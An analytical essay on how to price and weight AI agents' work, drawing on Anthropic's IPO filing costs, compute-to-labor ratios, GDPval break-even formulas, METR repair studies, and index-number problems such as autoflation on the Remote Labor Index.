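The best public figures on pay come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its costs before selling shares to the public. Its October prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), left out the third quarter, but an amendment added it a week later. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that the company's 5,300 employees cost it just over $1.7 billion that quarter, including $1.1 billion in stock. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the average at $106,920 per employee per month.

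Turning that into an hourly price requires several choices:

| What counts as pay | Hours per week | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All staff costs | 40 | $617 |
| All staff costs | 60 | $411 |
| Staff costs without stock | 40 | about $220 |
| Staff costs plus donation matching | 40 | about $1,340 |

The last row adds $2 billion in non-cash charges that Nolan reports for a program matching employees' donations. It is debatable whether these charges count as pay, but they are larger than the whole staff bill. The invented fault's $10,000 is 7 to 45 times the cost of an average hour, depending on the row.

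These prices are also a little low if 5,300 is the headcount at the end of the quarter. 杨 reports that the workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. At a steady growth rate, headcount would have averaged about 4,700 during the quarter, which would raise the $617 to roughly $690.

These averages cover all employees, including lawyers and salespeople, but engineers and researchers probably cost more. Kabir notes that competition for specialists has pushed total annual pay packages into seven figures. Meta recruited one researcher, who left after a year, with a package reportedly worth over $1 billion.

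### How much computing goes with each hour

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, close to six times its staff costs. Some of that went to serving customers, so the figure overstates the resources researchers and engineers had. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers.

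Subtracting the third quarter from the nine-month staff costs of $4.8 billion that 杨 reports leaves about $3.1 billion for the first half. The table combines these figures with earlier ones that Epoch AI compiled for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai:

| Company and period | Research compute | Staff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion, including other costs | 1.4 |
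| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | over $4.4 billion | $3.1 billion | over 1.4 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 3.0 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 2.5 |

Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports of projections made in late 2025. The ratio in the first row is also too low because that row includes "other costs".

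OpenAI's computing budget is larger. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. For illustration, if OpenAI employed 10,000 people at Anthropic's average cost, its staff would cost about $13 billion a year and its computing almost four times as much.

A fault that costs $10,000 an hour is fairly small at the scale of a frontier lab. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) describes an agreement under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-center clusters. That is about $1.7 million an hour, so a fault that idled 1% of the capacity would waste about $17,000 an hour.

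But few engineering hours affect that much computing. The most expensive delays presumably happen during the final training run of a flagship model, and Epoch AI finds that such runs account for a small fraction of spending on research compute. Its median estimate for MiniMax, excluding one family of models, was about 12%, similar to OpenAI's share. Much of the rest goes to experiments. A fault in a small experiment stops fewer chips, and other jobs can use them.

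### The average hour and the last hour

The simplest way to estimate compute-leveraged value is to divide a lab's computing bill by its staff's hours. For Anthropic in the third quarter, this gives about $3,600 an hour. Dividing revenue the same way gives about $6,200. Both are averages that include everything the chips contributed, not just the staff's work. If one engineer took a day off, Anthropic wouldn't lose $3,600 for each of the eight hours, because the chips would still be running other people's jobs.

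The marginal value of an hour is what one more hour would add, or what the lab would lose if it had one fewer. Suppose a lab's most useful hour of engineering today would end the $10,000 outage. The next most useful hour is worth $1,500, and those after it $400, $300 and $200. If engineers cost $300 an hour and the lab can hire as many hours as it likes, it should buy four. Those four hours are worth $3,050 on average, but the last one is worth only the $300 it costs.

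This is the usual argument for treating wages as a measure of value. A firm that is free to hire does so until the marginal value of an hour equals its pay, even though the firm's most valuable hour here is worth 33 times its pay.

There is a good argument here for pay-based weights. If an agent takes over the outage from an engineer who would have fixed it just as quickly, the lab gains an hour of the engineer's time, not $10,000. That hour goes to the fifth job on the list, worth $200. Delay-based weights are better when the agent is faster than the engineer, or can start at 3 a.m. when nobody is awake, because the run then restarts sooner.

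### When dividing compute by hours almost works

Under some assumptions, the ratio of compute spending to hours does give a rough marginal value. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress depends on research labor L and research compute C:

progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

With these exponents, 1% more labor gives about 0.55% more progress, and 1% more compute gives about 0.45%. Let V be the money value of progress, and assume for simplicity that it is proportional to progress. One more hour of labor is then worth 0.55V ÷ L, and one more dollar of compute is worth 0.45V ÷ C. If the lab buys compute until the last dollar returns exactly a dollar, V equals C ÷ 0.45, and so

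value of one more hour = (0.55 ÷ 0.45) × C ÷ L ≈ 1.22 × compute spending per hour of labor

Anthropic's research compute in 2025 cost 1.4 times as much as its staff. If all the staff are counted as researchers, this would make the marginal hour worth about 1.7 times its pay. If only half of the staff costs were for research, the hour would be worth about 3.5 times its pay. Both estimates are far below 33, as one would expect if outages are a small part of the job.

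But the result depends on how easily the lab can substitute labor for compute. Suppose instead that every experiment needs exactly one hour of a researcher's time and $2,000 of computing, and that all the lab's chips are already in use. An extra hour of research time adds nothing, because there is nowhere to run the experiment. If half the chips were idle, the extra hour would allow another experiment. The lab's total spending and headcount don't show which case applies.

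Labor in Tadepalli's version also includes work by AI, so some of the value of the marginal hour may be due to AI agents. The ratio can also rise without any change in what engineers do. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports much faster growth than that of the company's headcount, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, compute spending per employee grows by about 60% a year.

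### Why pay and marginal value may stay apart

Labs can't hire as many engineers as they want at the wage they already pay. If a lab has to raise its offer to attract one more specialist, it may have to raise everyone else's pay too. Suppose a lab has 100 engineers at $300 an hour and could recruit another only by paying all of them $303. The new engineer would cost $303 an hour plus a $3 raise for each of the other 100, or $603 in total. The lab would therefore stop hiring even if another hour of engineering were worth up to $603, about twice what it pays.

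Computing budgets are also slow to change. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) finds that the company can't cancel 70%, by value, of $630 billion in infrastructure contracts. A lab with commitments like these can't quickly shift money from chips to hiring. If it has too few engineers for its chips, an extra hour of engineering could be worth much more than the engineer's pay until hiring catches up. If it has too few chips, the hour could be worth less than the pay.

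Secrecy probably adds to the gap. A lab can't hire someone from a freelance site to fix a bug in its training code, and a new employee needs clearance to see the code and weeks to learn it. Rival employers can't see exactly what an engineer has done, so they may offer what a typical engineer is worth. Someone who knows one lab's cluster unusually well could therefore be worth thousands of dollars an hour there but only an ordinary salary elsewhere.

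However, a lab may pay some researchers more than their work is worth. It may pay someone mainly to keep them from joining a competitor, and stock can turn out to be worth far more or less than the lab expected when granting it. The gap between pay and value may also differ between researchers.

### Choosing items by delay

OpenAI has built an evaluation from problems chosen for the delay they caused, without having to put a dollar value on each one. OpenAI-Proof Q&A, described in the 2025 GPT-5 system card, consists of 20 research and engineering bottlenecks from inside OpenAI that each delayed a major project by at least a day. The model being tested is given the relevant code and run records and has to diagnose what went wrong.

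This selects items by delay but doesn't weight them by it. A bottleneck that caused a one-day delay counts as much as one that caused a two-week delay, so a score of 50% doesn't mean the model could have prevented half of the lost time. With 20 items, each moves the score by five points, and at 50% the standard error is about 11 points. Weighting the items by days lost would increase the standard error.

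The rule also favors problems that people found hard. A fault that idles 4,000 accelerators and takes an engineer 20 minutes to fix never qualifies, even though it costs as much per minute as one that lasts all day. So a model could do badly on the evaluation and still be very useful for ordinary outages.

Agents may lower their own scores on future versions of the evaluation. OpenAI reports that its researchers now use coding agents throughout the day. If agents clear 60 of 100 potential bottlenecks within an hour, only the other 40 can become long delays. An evaluation drawn from those 40 would make the same agents look nearly useless, although they had cleared most of the bottlenecks. Evaluators could partly avoid this by also sampling short delays and recording which problems an agent had already attempted.

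The selection rule still seems sensible for finding out whether models can handle the problems that hold up a lab most. Ordinary tickets would contain few such problems, and experts can properly check a small set of them. But a set chosen this way can't show what share of a lab's engineering a model could do.

### How far to trust delay-based values

The most common objection to delay-based values, that people guess them afterwards, is only partly true of outages. A cluster's logs can show how many chips stood idle and for how long, which is better evidence than most estimates of benefit have. People still have to guess what would have happened without the fix, and that guess is much harder for work that didn't end an outage. For example, nobody can look up how many weeks a project saved because a researcher dropped a bad idea early.

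Adding up delays can count the same loss twice. Suppose two unrelated faults stop the same 4,000 accelerators for the same six hours. Each ticket records a $60,000 loss, so the tickets total $120,000, but the lab lost only $60,000. Fixing only one fault would have saved nothing. OpenAI similarly says its own research has so many potential bottlenecks that overall progress probably won't keep pace with measures such as how fast researchers contribute code.

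The price of an accelerator affects the score when an evaluator values some items by the chips a delay leaves idle and others by engineers' pay. If the evaluator values every item by idle chips at the same rate, the rate cancels out, just as an hourly wage does. In the ten-item example, doubling the price to $5 an hour would lower the agent's score from 21% to 12%, even though its work would be the same.

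A lab may also pay several prices for compute at once. According to Nolan, Anthropic's filing says that compute bought under short-term commitments costs "significantly more" than compute from its multi-year deals. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5 billion, about half of its total, on short-term compute in the third quarter. The higher price is the right one for an outage if the company would replace the lost chip time on the short-term market, but neither price is clearly right if it would just finish later.

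An evaluator can avoid some of this by reporting idle accelerator-hours alongside dollars. The hypothetical fault wastes 4,000 accelerator-hours for every hour it lasts, regardless of rental prices. Comparing different generations of chips would still require a conversion, but a chip's speed changes less than its rental price.

The most serious objection is that the lab being measured would set the values. A lab that wanted to seem less automated could give the fix its delay-based value and report 21%, while one that wanted to impress investors could value work by pay and report 90%. Either choice would be defensible. Outsiders usually can't check because the logs, contracts and tickets are private.

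Some of those records may become easier to inspect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute, and the company plans to embed outside evaluators with access to internal data. Allocation figures alone wouldn't show the value of a single ticket, but an embedded evaluator could compare a claimed delay with the cluster's logs and ask who else was available to fix the fault. The lab should also have to record the items' values before any agent attempts them, so that it can't later raise the weights of the ones its agents completed.

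## When does an agent cost less than an engineer on the same item?

A single run of an agent usually costs far less than an engineer's time on the same item. But the agent's total cost also includes failed runs, the time people spend checking and repairing its work, and the damage from errors nobody catches.

Ticket D, the missing tests, took an engineer four hours, or $400 at $100 an hour. The table adds the agent's costs one at a time, using invented figures:

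| Cost added | Running total | Engineer's cost ÷ total |
|---|---|---|
| One run at $8 | $8 | 50 |
| Failed runs, if half of all runs pass the automatic tests | $16 | 25 |
| 45 minutes of review | $91 | 4.4 |
| One hour of repair | $191 | 2.1 |
| Undetected errors: a 1% chance of $5,000 in damage | $241 | 1.7 |

The run cost is the inference cost (what it costs to run the model) plus the cost of any tools or computing power the agent uses. Inference cost depends on how many tokens, or word fragments, the model reads and writes. An agent usually resends its whole history to the model at each step. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of research on agent costs, notes that the final answer is only a small fraction of a coding agent's tokens.

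According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An agent that takes 50 steps, reads 60,000 tokens per step and writes 100,000 in total would cost $28. But OpenAI charges $0.40 per million tokens for cached input, which the model has recently read. If 90% of the input were cached, the run would cost about $7.50.

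Dividing the run cost by the success rate accounts for failed runs. METR (2026), in a note on measures of agent ability, calls the result the cost-of-pass. This calculation treats every attempt as having the same independent chance of success, and the $16 in the table also leaves out any cost of using the tests to identify successes.

Review is the time a person spends deciding whether to accept the work, and repair is the time spent making it acceptable. The last row should include only the agent's extra risk compared with an engineer, because engineers also make mistakes. Liu and Li treat risk as a separate cost because actions such as deleting data use few tokens but can do a lot of harm.

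Adding everything up gives the cost per completed item:

cost per completed item = M ÷ p + R + F + uD

M is the run cost, p the chance that a run passes the tests, R the review cost, and F the repair cost. The last term is u, the extra chance of an undetected error, times D, the damage that error would do.

### GDPval's formulas

Most office work has no automatic tests, so a person has to review every attempt. *GDPval* estimates the cost of trying a model once and having an expert do the task if the result isn't good enough:

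expected cost = M + R + (1 − w)H

H is the cost of the expert doing the task, and R is the cost of the expert reviewing the model's work. The model's win rate against human experts, w, stands in for the chance that the expert accepts its work. On the 220 public tasks, H averaged $361 and R averaged $86, for 109 minutes of review.

A GPT-5 run cost about $0.76, or 1/474 of the $361 it cost to have an expert do the task. But an expert also has to review each output, which costs $86, and redo the task when the output isn't good enough. With a win rate of 39%, the expected cost is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. The expert working alone costs only 1.18 times as much.

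Trying the model saves money when M + R + (1 − w)H is less than H, which means that

w > (M + R) ÷ H

For GPT-5, the right-hand side is $86.76 ÷ $361, so the break-even win rate is about 24%. GPT-4o's win rate was only 12.5%. Its runs cost about seven cents, but trying it raised the average cost to $402, because each review took $86 of expert time and the expert usually had to do the task anyway.

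The expert can also keep trying the model until a result is good enough. The expected cost is then (M + R) ÷ w, which has the same break-even point. For GPT-5 this cost is about $222, a ratio of 1.63. Repeated attempts save money with a good model but add to the cost with a bad one such as GPT-4o, which would need eight attempts on average, at a total cost of nearly $690.

Repeated attempts don't help if a model always fails on the same tasks. Suppose GPT-5 always succeeds on 39% of tasks and always fails on the rest. A second attempt at the failures would raise the average cost from $307 to $360 without fixing any of them. In practice, retries probably fix some failures but not others, since GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon. *GDPval* argues that its formula may instead understate the savings from using models, because experts would improve their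 prompts after each failure and get faster at reviewing.

These 2025 figures are out of date. OpenAI gave no GDPval score for its newer GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), so an update has to use scores from slightly older models. The last two rows below combine the wins-or-ties rates of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 with the $7.50 run cost calculated above for GPT-6.2 Astra.

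| Model | Win rate | Run cost | Ratio, one try | Ratio, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | 1.18 | 1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | $7.50 (assumed) | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | $7.50 (assumed) | 2.4 | 3.3 |

At GPT-5.5's win rate, one try costs about $148 on average, and $86 of that is review, so a cheaper model would hardly help. Artificial Analysis finds that GPT-6.2 Sol matches the older GPT-6 Astra on its index at about 15% of the cost per task. Cutting the $7.50 cost of a run to 15% would lower the $148 by only about 4%. Even a free model that always succeeded would reach a ratio of only 4.2 if review still cost $86.

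Valuing experts' time more highly doesn't help much either, because the same people do the review. If an expert's hour were worth twice the wage, H and R would both double and the break-even rate would stay at about 24%.

The formulas favor the human in one respect, by counting the expert's own work as always acceptable and leaving out any cost of reviewing it. If a supervisor also spent $86 checking everything the expert produced, GPT-5's one-try ratio would rise from 1.18 to 1.24.

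They also leave out catastrophic mistakes, which could matter more. Of GPT-5's losing deliverables, 3% were catastrophic, or roughly 1.8% of all its work. One try with the model saves $54 per task, but if reviewers missed a tenth of the catastrophic deliverables, an average loss of about $30,000 from each would cancel that saving.

### When the tests pass but the work isn't finished

Automated tests can make review cheaper by rejecting bad work before anyone reads it. But a change that passes them may still not be good enough to use.

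In a March 2026 study, METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes written by AI models for issues in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They didn't know which changes came from people.

The maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI changes that passed. That figure is adjusted for how strict or inconsistent they were, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

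If reviewers reject half of the versions of ticket D that pass the tests and the agent starts again after each rejection, an accepted version takes two rounds of runs and review on average, which cost $182. Repairing the first version instead costs nearly the same, $191. But some rejections were about code style, which might take minutes to fix, while others were for changes that didn't solve the problem.

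METR's 2025 *Research Update* on an earlier experiment estimates the time needed to repair an agent's work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and its changes passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and found none ready to merge.

They estimated that repairs would take 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes for the four changes that had passed the tests. The maintainers had spent 1.3 hours on each issue on average, so even the changes that passed needed about a third of that time in repairs. Starting from the agent's version would save 36 minutes on average, but if reviewing it took longer than that, working from scratch would be faster.

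These repair times are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original fixes, but they suggest that GDPval's formula is too pessimistic because it counts the full human cost for every failure. If experts could repair GPT-5's failures in the same proportion of the original time (42 minutes out of 78), its one-try ratio would be about 1.8 instead of 1.18.

Agents could also do some of the repairs themselves. All four changes that passed the tests in the 2025 experiment lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. An agent might add these if asked. In both studies, METR judged the agents' first submissions, whereas human developers normally revise their work after feedback. Letting the agent revise would save repair time, but the reviewer would have to check the change again.

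### Cheap agents and cheap workers

Zhou and colleagues compared models' inference costs on office tasks with what people would charge, which averaged $6.86 per task. The last column below applies GDPval's break-even formula, assuming that review takes the same share of human time as in GDPval. That would put the cost of review at about $1.85 per task.

| | Cost per task | Time per task | Break-even acceptance rate |
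|---|---|---|---|
| Human | $6.86 | 139 min | |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | $0.22 | 12 min | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.61 | 11 min | 36% |
| Kimi K2.6 | $0.77 | 23 min | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.48 | 31 min | 49% |
| MiniMax M3 | $1.76 | 137 min | 53% |

Inference costs matter much more here than in GDPval because human labor costs only about $3 an hour. MiniMax M3's run costs $1.76, a quarter of the human price, and takes almost as long as the human. A lab engineer costs hundreds of dollars an hour, so $1.76 would be negligible by comparison.

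The models probably don't reach these acceptance rates. GLM-5.2 scored above 50 out of 100 on only 14% of the tasks, and 50 seems a low standard for work someone would accept. But people scored above 50 on only 21%, so the formula's assumption that the worker always succeeds is also wrong. The human scores also come from the best of at least two submissions per task, so getting that quality from real workers would mean paying for every submission, which would cost more than $6.86.

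### Do agents lose their cost advantage on longer tasks?

An eight-hour task should cost more than a one-hour task, whether an agent or an engineer does it. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from a more worrying possibility, that agents are using more computing power relative to the human cost of the same task. If an agent's run costs $10 on a task that costs $100 with an engineer, and $80 on one that costs $800, the agent costs a tenth as much in both cases. If the longer run costs $400 instead, the agent costs half as much as the engineer, before counting the cost of any review.

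In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to compare the costs of agents and engineers using a METR chart of time horizon against spending. He divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get a price per hour of human work. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same rate as METR's human engineers. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it would still fail half the time.

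Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, but I would put less weight on it. He notes that METR based its price estimates for the OpenAI models on an older, expensive model, so the true costs may be several times lower. Dividing a spending limit by the horizon also overstates the cost of a typical task, because the limit has to cover the longest successful runs and most runs stop well before reaching it.

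Better evidence comes from METR (2026), which had six models try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. METR spent up to $10,000 per run, over five days. It estimates that a person needs about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

From this, METR calculates the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, at $3,300, followed by GPT-5.5 at $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero.

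By the end of its run, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster, which a person could have done for about $3,750. The project's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of that speedup, which reduces the equivalent human cost to about $2,250.

In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on computing power for experiments, and inference was the smaller part. METR thinks its setup wasted much of that computing power, but doubts that a more efficient setup would change the horizons dramatically. So for research tasks, an estimate of run cost based only on token prices could be several times too low.

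The horizons also depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 in human work, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, below GPT-5.5's $160. If it costs $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the experiment didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and even newer models have come out since. The exact horizons are probably out of date, but agents may well still gain less from each extra dollar than people do.

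### What a cost limit does to a weighted score

A weighted score normally gives full credit for an item no matter how much the agent spent on it. An evaluator who wants to know what is worth handing over can count only the items that the agent completes for less than an engineer would cost. The table shows this for the five tickets, with engineers at $100 an hour and invented agent costs that include review, repair and undetected errors:

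| Ticket | Engineer | Agent | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: dashboard link | $100 | $60 | yes |
| B: server setting | $100 | $130 | no |
| C: export button | $200 | $90 | yes |
| D: missing tests | $400 | $241 | yes |
| E: data pipeline | $3,200 | fails | no |

The cost limit lowers the unweighted score from 80% to 60% and the time-weighted score from 20% to 17.5%. The value-weighted score falls from 60% to 10% because the agent no longer gets credit for ticket B, which was worth $5,000. That ticket changes live servers, so somebody has to check the work carefully, and the checking puts its cost over the limit.

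But the team still gets the $5,000 benefit, because an engineer fixes the setting for $100. A value-weighted score with a cost limit therefore shows how much of the value comes from items worth delegating, not how much the team would gain by delegating them.

The actual saving is smaller than any of these scores. If the team gives A, C and D to the agent and the other two items to engineers, it pays $3,691 instead of $4,000, about 8% less.

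Even that assumes the team knows in advance which tickets to delegate. If it also tries the agent on ticket E and gives up after spending $400 on runs and review, it ends up $91 worse off than if it had never used the agent. The attempt could still be reasonable, because by GDPval's break-even formula, spending $400 to avoid $3,200 of work is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 12.5%.

Evaluators often set a flat limit instead, such as the $50 per project that most agents had on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026. On the five tickets, $50 would be half the engineer's cost for ticket A but less than 2% for ticket E. A flat limit is therefore most likely to stop agents on long items, which lowers the time-weighted score more than the unweighted one. Setting the limit as a share of each item's human cost avoids this but requires estimating that cost for every item.

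### Paying more for speed

An agent that costs more than an engineer can still be the better choice if it finishes sooner. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because agents need fewer steps and look up less. Agents are also getting faster. In OpenAI's simulations of computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

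Review can use up most of that advantage. GPT-5 produced GDPval deliverables 90 times as fast as the experts. With review and failed attempts included, trying GPT-5 once was only 1.12 times as fast as having the expert do the task.

A team can also pay for speed by running several agents at once. If each run on ticket D has an independent 50% chance of passing the tests, four simultaneous runs have a 94% chance of at least one passing. The four runs cost $32, compared with an average of $16 for running one at a time until one passes, but the team waits only as long as a single run takes.

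Extra spending on speed is worthwhile when it costs less than the delay it avoids. The network fault costs a lab $10,000 for every hour a training run is down. If an engineer who costs $300 an hour fixes it in an hour, the total is $10,300. If an agent fixes it in 10 minutes for $1,000, the total is about $2,700. But if an engineer then has to spend 50 minutes checking the agent's fix before anyone restarts the run, the total rises to about $11,250, which is more than if the engineer had done the job alone.

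## Do weights from past work hold once agents change what gets done?

When agents make some kinds of work cheaper, a team orders more of that work, and weights from last year's tickets no longer match this year's work. Statisticians who measure inflation have the same problem. They compare what a basket of goods costs in two periods, and they have to choose which period's purchases make up the basket. A Laspeyres index uses purchases from the first period, and a Paasche index uses those from the second. Because buyers shift towards whatever has become cheaper, a Laspeyres index usually shows a smaller fall in prices than a Paasche index.

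Suppose a team spends 60 hours a month on debugging, where agents succeed 30% of the time, and 40 hours on small internal tools, where they succeed 90% of the time. With those hours as weights, the agents score 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 90% = 54%. Because building tools with agents takes so little engineer time, the team starts asking for more. Soon each month's tools would have taken 240 hours to build without agents, while debugging stays at 60. The score is now 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 90% = 78%, although the agents haven't improved at either kind of work.

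The 54% score uses the old mix of work, and the 78% score uses the new mix. The new score counts 200 hours of tool-building in full, which overstates their worth, because the team could have bought those hours before at an engineer's hourly cost and chose not to.

### What the added work is worth

The extra tools still have some value, since someone requests and checks them. Suppose a tool that took an hour by hand now takes six minutes of a person's time. The team wants it at six minutes but didn't want it at an hour, so it is worth somewhere between the two. The extra tools, which would have taken 200 hours by hand, are then worth between 20 and 200 engineer hours. Counting them as 20 hours would give a score of 60%.

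The true figure lies between 60% and 78%, depending on how demand for tools grew as the time each one took fell. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, the gain equals the area under a demand curve, which plots how much of a task people do against the time it takes per unit. If demand rose in a straight line as the time per tool fell from 60 minutes to six, the extra tools would be worth 33 minutes each on average, or 110 hours in total, and the score would be 73%. If the team wanted hardly any of the extra tools until the time was close to six minutes, the score would be close to 60%.

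The second case may be common. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac as cheap as a Toyota, rather than one that makes every car cheaper. In one of the draft's examples, someone spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. If the rest of the eight-hour day is unchanged, those five minutes would count as about half the day's work under new-mix weights.

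A more extreme example is a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Households spend almost nothing on gold, so the gain measured with the old basket is close to zero. If they then start spending 1% of their income on gold pipes and pans, the new basket would cost about twice their income at the old price of gold. They would seem twice as rich, even though steel pans worked nearly as well as gold ones.

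The choice of basket also matters for estimates of how much faster AI makes people. METR (2026) calls the speed-up "uplift" and puts three versions of it in order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

In METR's example, an engineer writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. If value is the square root of the product of the two counts, it rises by 41%.

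The range widens quickly as the speed-up grows. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the three figures are 67%, 124% and 200%.

This order holds only if people divide their time to get the most value and know how much AI helps with each task. Doing twice as much of everything must also be worth twice as much. METR acknowledges that the order can reverse in practice, for example if people misjudge where AI saves them time.

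Even when the hours for each kind of work are held fixed, the items within a category can change. METR makes this criticism of a 2025 estimate that Claude raises productivity by about 17%. The estimate weights occupational tasks by their importance before AI, but its fivefold speed-up comes from the jobs people bring to Claude, which are probably the ones where it helps most.

The same could be true of the team's tools. If agents complete 90% of the new tools but would have completed only 70% of the kinds the team used to build, the correct old-mix score is 46%.

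### Weights from the hours people still work

Weighting each kind of work by the hours people spend on it now avoids guessing how long the new work would have taken by hand, but people increasingly spend those hours on work that agents can't do.

The old mix was 60 hours of debugging and 40 hours of tool-building. If agents do 30% of the debugging and 90% of the tool-building, people are left with 42 hours of debugging and four hours of tool-building, ignoring review. Weighted by these remaining hours, the agents score 35%. If the next model succeeds on 35% of debugging and 92% of tool-building, it would score 40% with the new weights. That is below the 54% its predecessor scored with the old weights, even though the new model is better at both kinds of work. With the old weights throughout, the score would rise from 54% to 58%.

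If the team also orders the extra tools, people spend 24 hours on the ones agents fail to build, and the first model scores 52%. That is close to the old-mix score only because the two kinds of drift happen to offset each other.

Human hours can move in either direction when AI speeds up a task. People may do so much more of it that it fills more of their day, or they may finish it quickly and spend the time on something that is still slow. Cunningham calculates the gain in output when a task that takes up 10% of working time becomes five times as fast:

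| When the task took 10% of working time | Gain if the task and other work need each other | Gain if one can replace the other |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12% | 40% |
| After AI | 26% | 9% |

A time share is hard to interpret without knowing when it was measured. The two columns assume moderate values for how easily people can switch between tasks (elasticities of substitution of 0.5 and 2), and nobody knows which is closer to the true value for AI research.

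Labs already report some drift towards slow work. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take a growing share of researchers' effort. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a large increase in new code has made human review a bottleneck.

The work that agents leave to people can require less skill than the work they take over. In its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic finds that AI-assisted tasks tend to require more education than the average task in the economy. Removing those tasks would lower the average skill level of the remaining work, though the effect differs between occupations. Weights based on the remaining hours could therefore shift towards routine work that agents do badly.

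### Autoflation, an index with a fixed basket

The Remote Labor Index, the set of 240 freelance projects, comes with a price index. Mazeika and colleagues call it "autoflation" and define it as the percentage fall in the cost of completing all the projects when a buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A₁, A₂, …) ÷ Σ H

H is the freelancer's price for a project, and each A is one tested agent's cost on that project. If an agent fails a project, its cost counts as infinite, so the minimum is either another agent's cost or the freelancer's price.

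For the five tickets, giving A, C and D to the agent cut the bill from $4,000 to $3,691, so autoflation would be 8%.

This is a Laspeyres index, since the quantities stay as they were when clients ordered the projects. Its big advantage is that changes in demand can't move it. If autoflation rises from one year to the next, some agent has completed a project that agents used to fail, or completed a project at lower cost than before. Mazeika and colleagues also recheck every apparent success, because one expensive project wrongly marked as complete could distort the index.

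In October 2025, autoflation was at most 4.6%. An agent can't save more than the price of the projects it completes, and the seven tested setups earned a combined $6,626 out of $143,991. Autoflation could have reached 4.6% only if no two setups had completed the same project and all the runs had been free.

The cost term matters more now that agents use bigger budgets. In its July 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed Claude Fable 5 up to $150 per project. A successful run that uses the full $150 saves $50 on a $200 project but nothing on a $100 project. If prices are lognormal, about 42% of the projects were priced below $150. Most runs presumably stopped below the limit, so these figures describe the worst case.

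Autoflation also leaves out the cost of failed runs, as if the buyer knew in advance which agent would succeed on which project. Running Fable 5 on all 240 projects at $150 each would cost $36,000. It completed about 38, which would be worth about $24,000 at the average project price. A buyer who tried it on every project at that cost would lose money, even though autoflation would be positive. The formula also omits the time a client spends checking the work.

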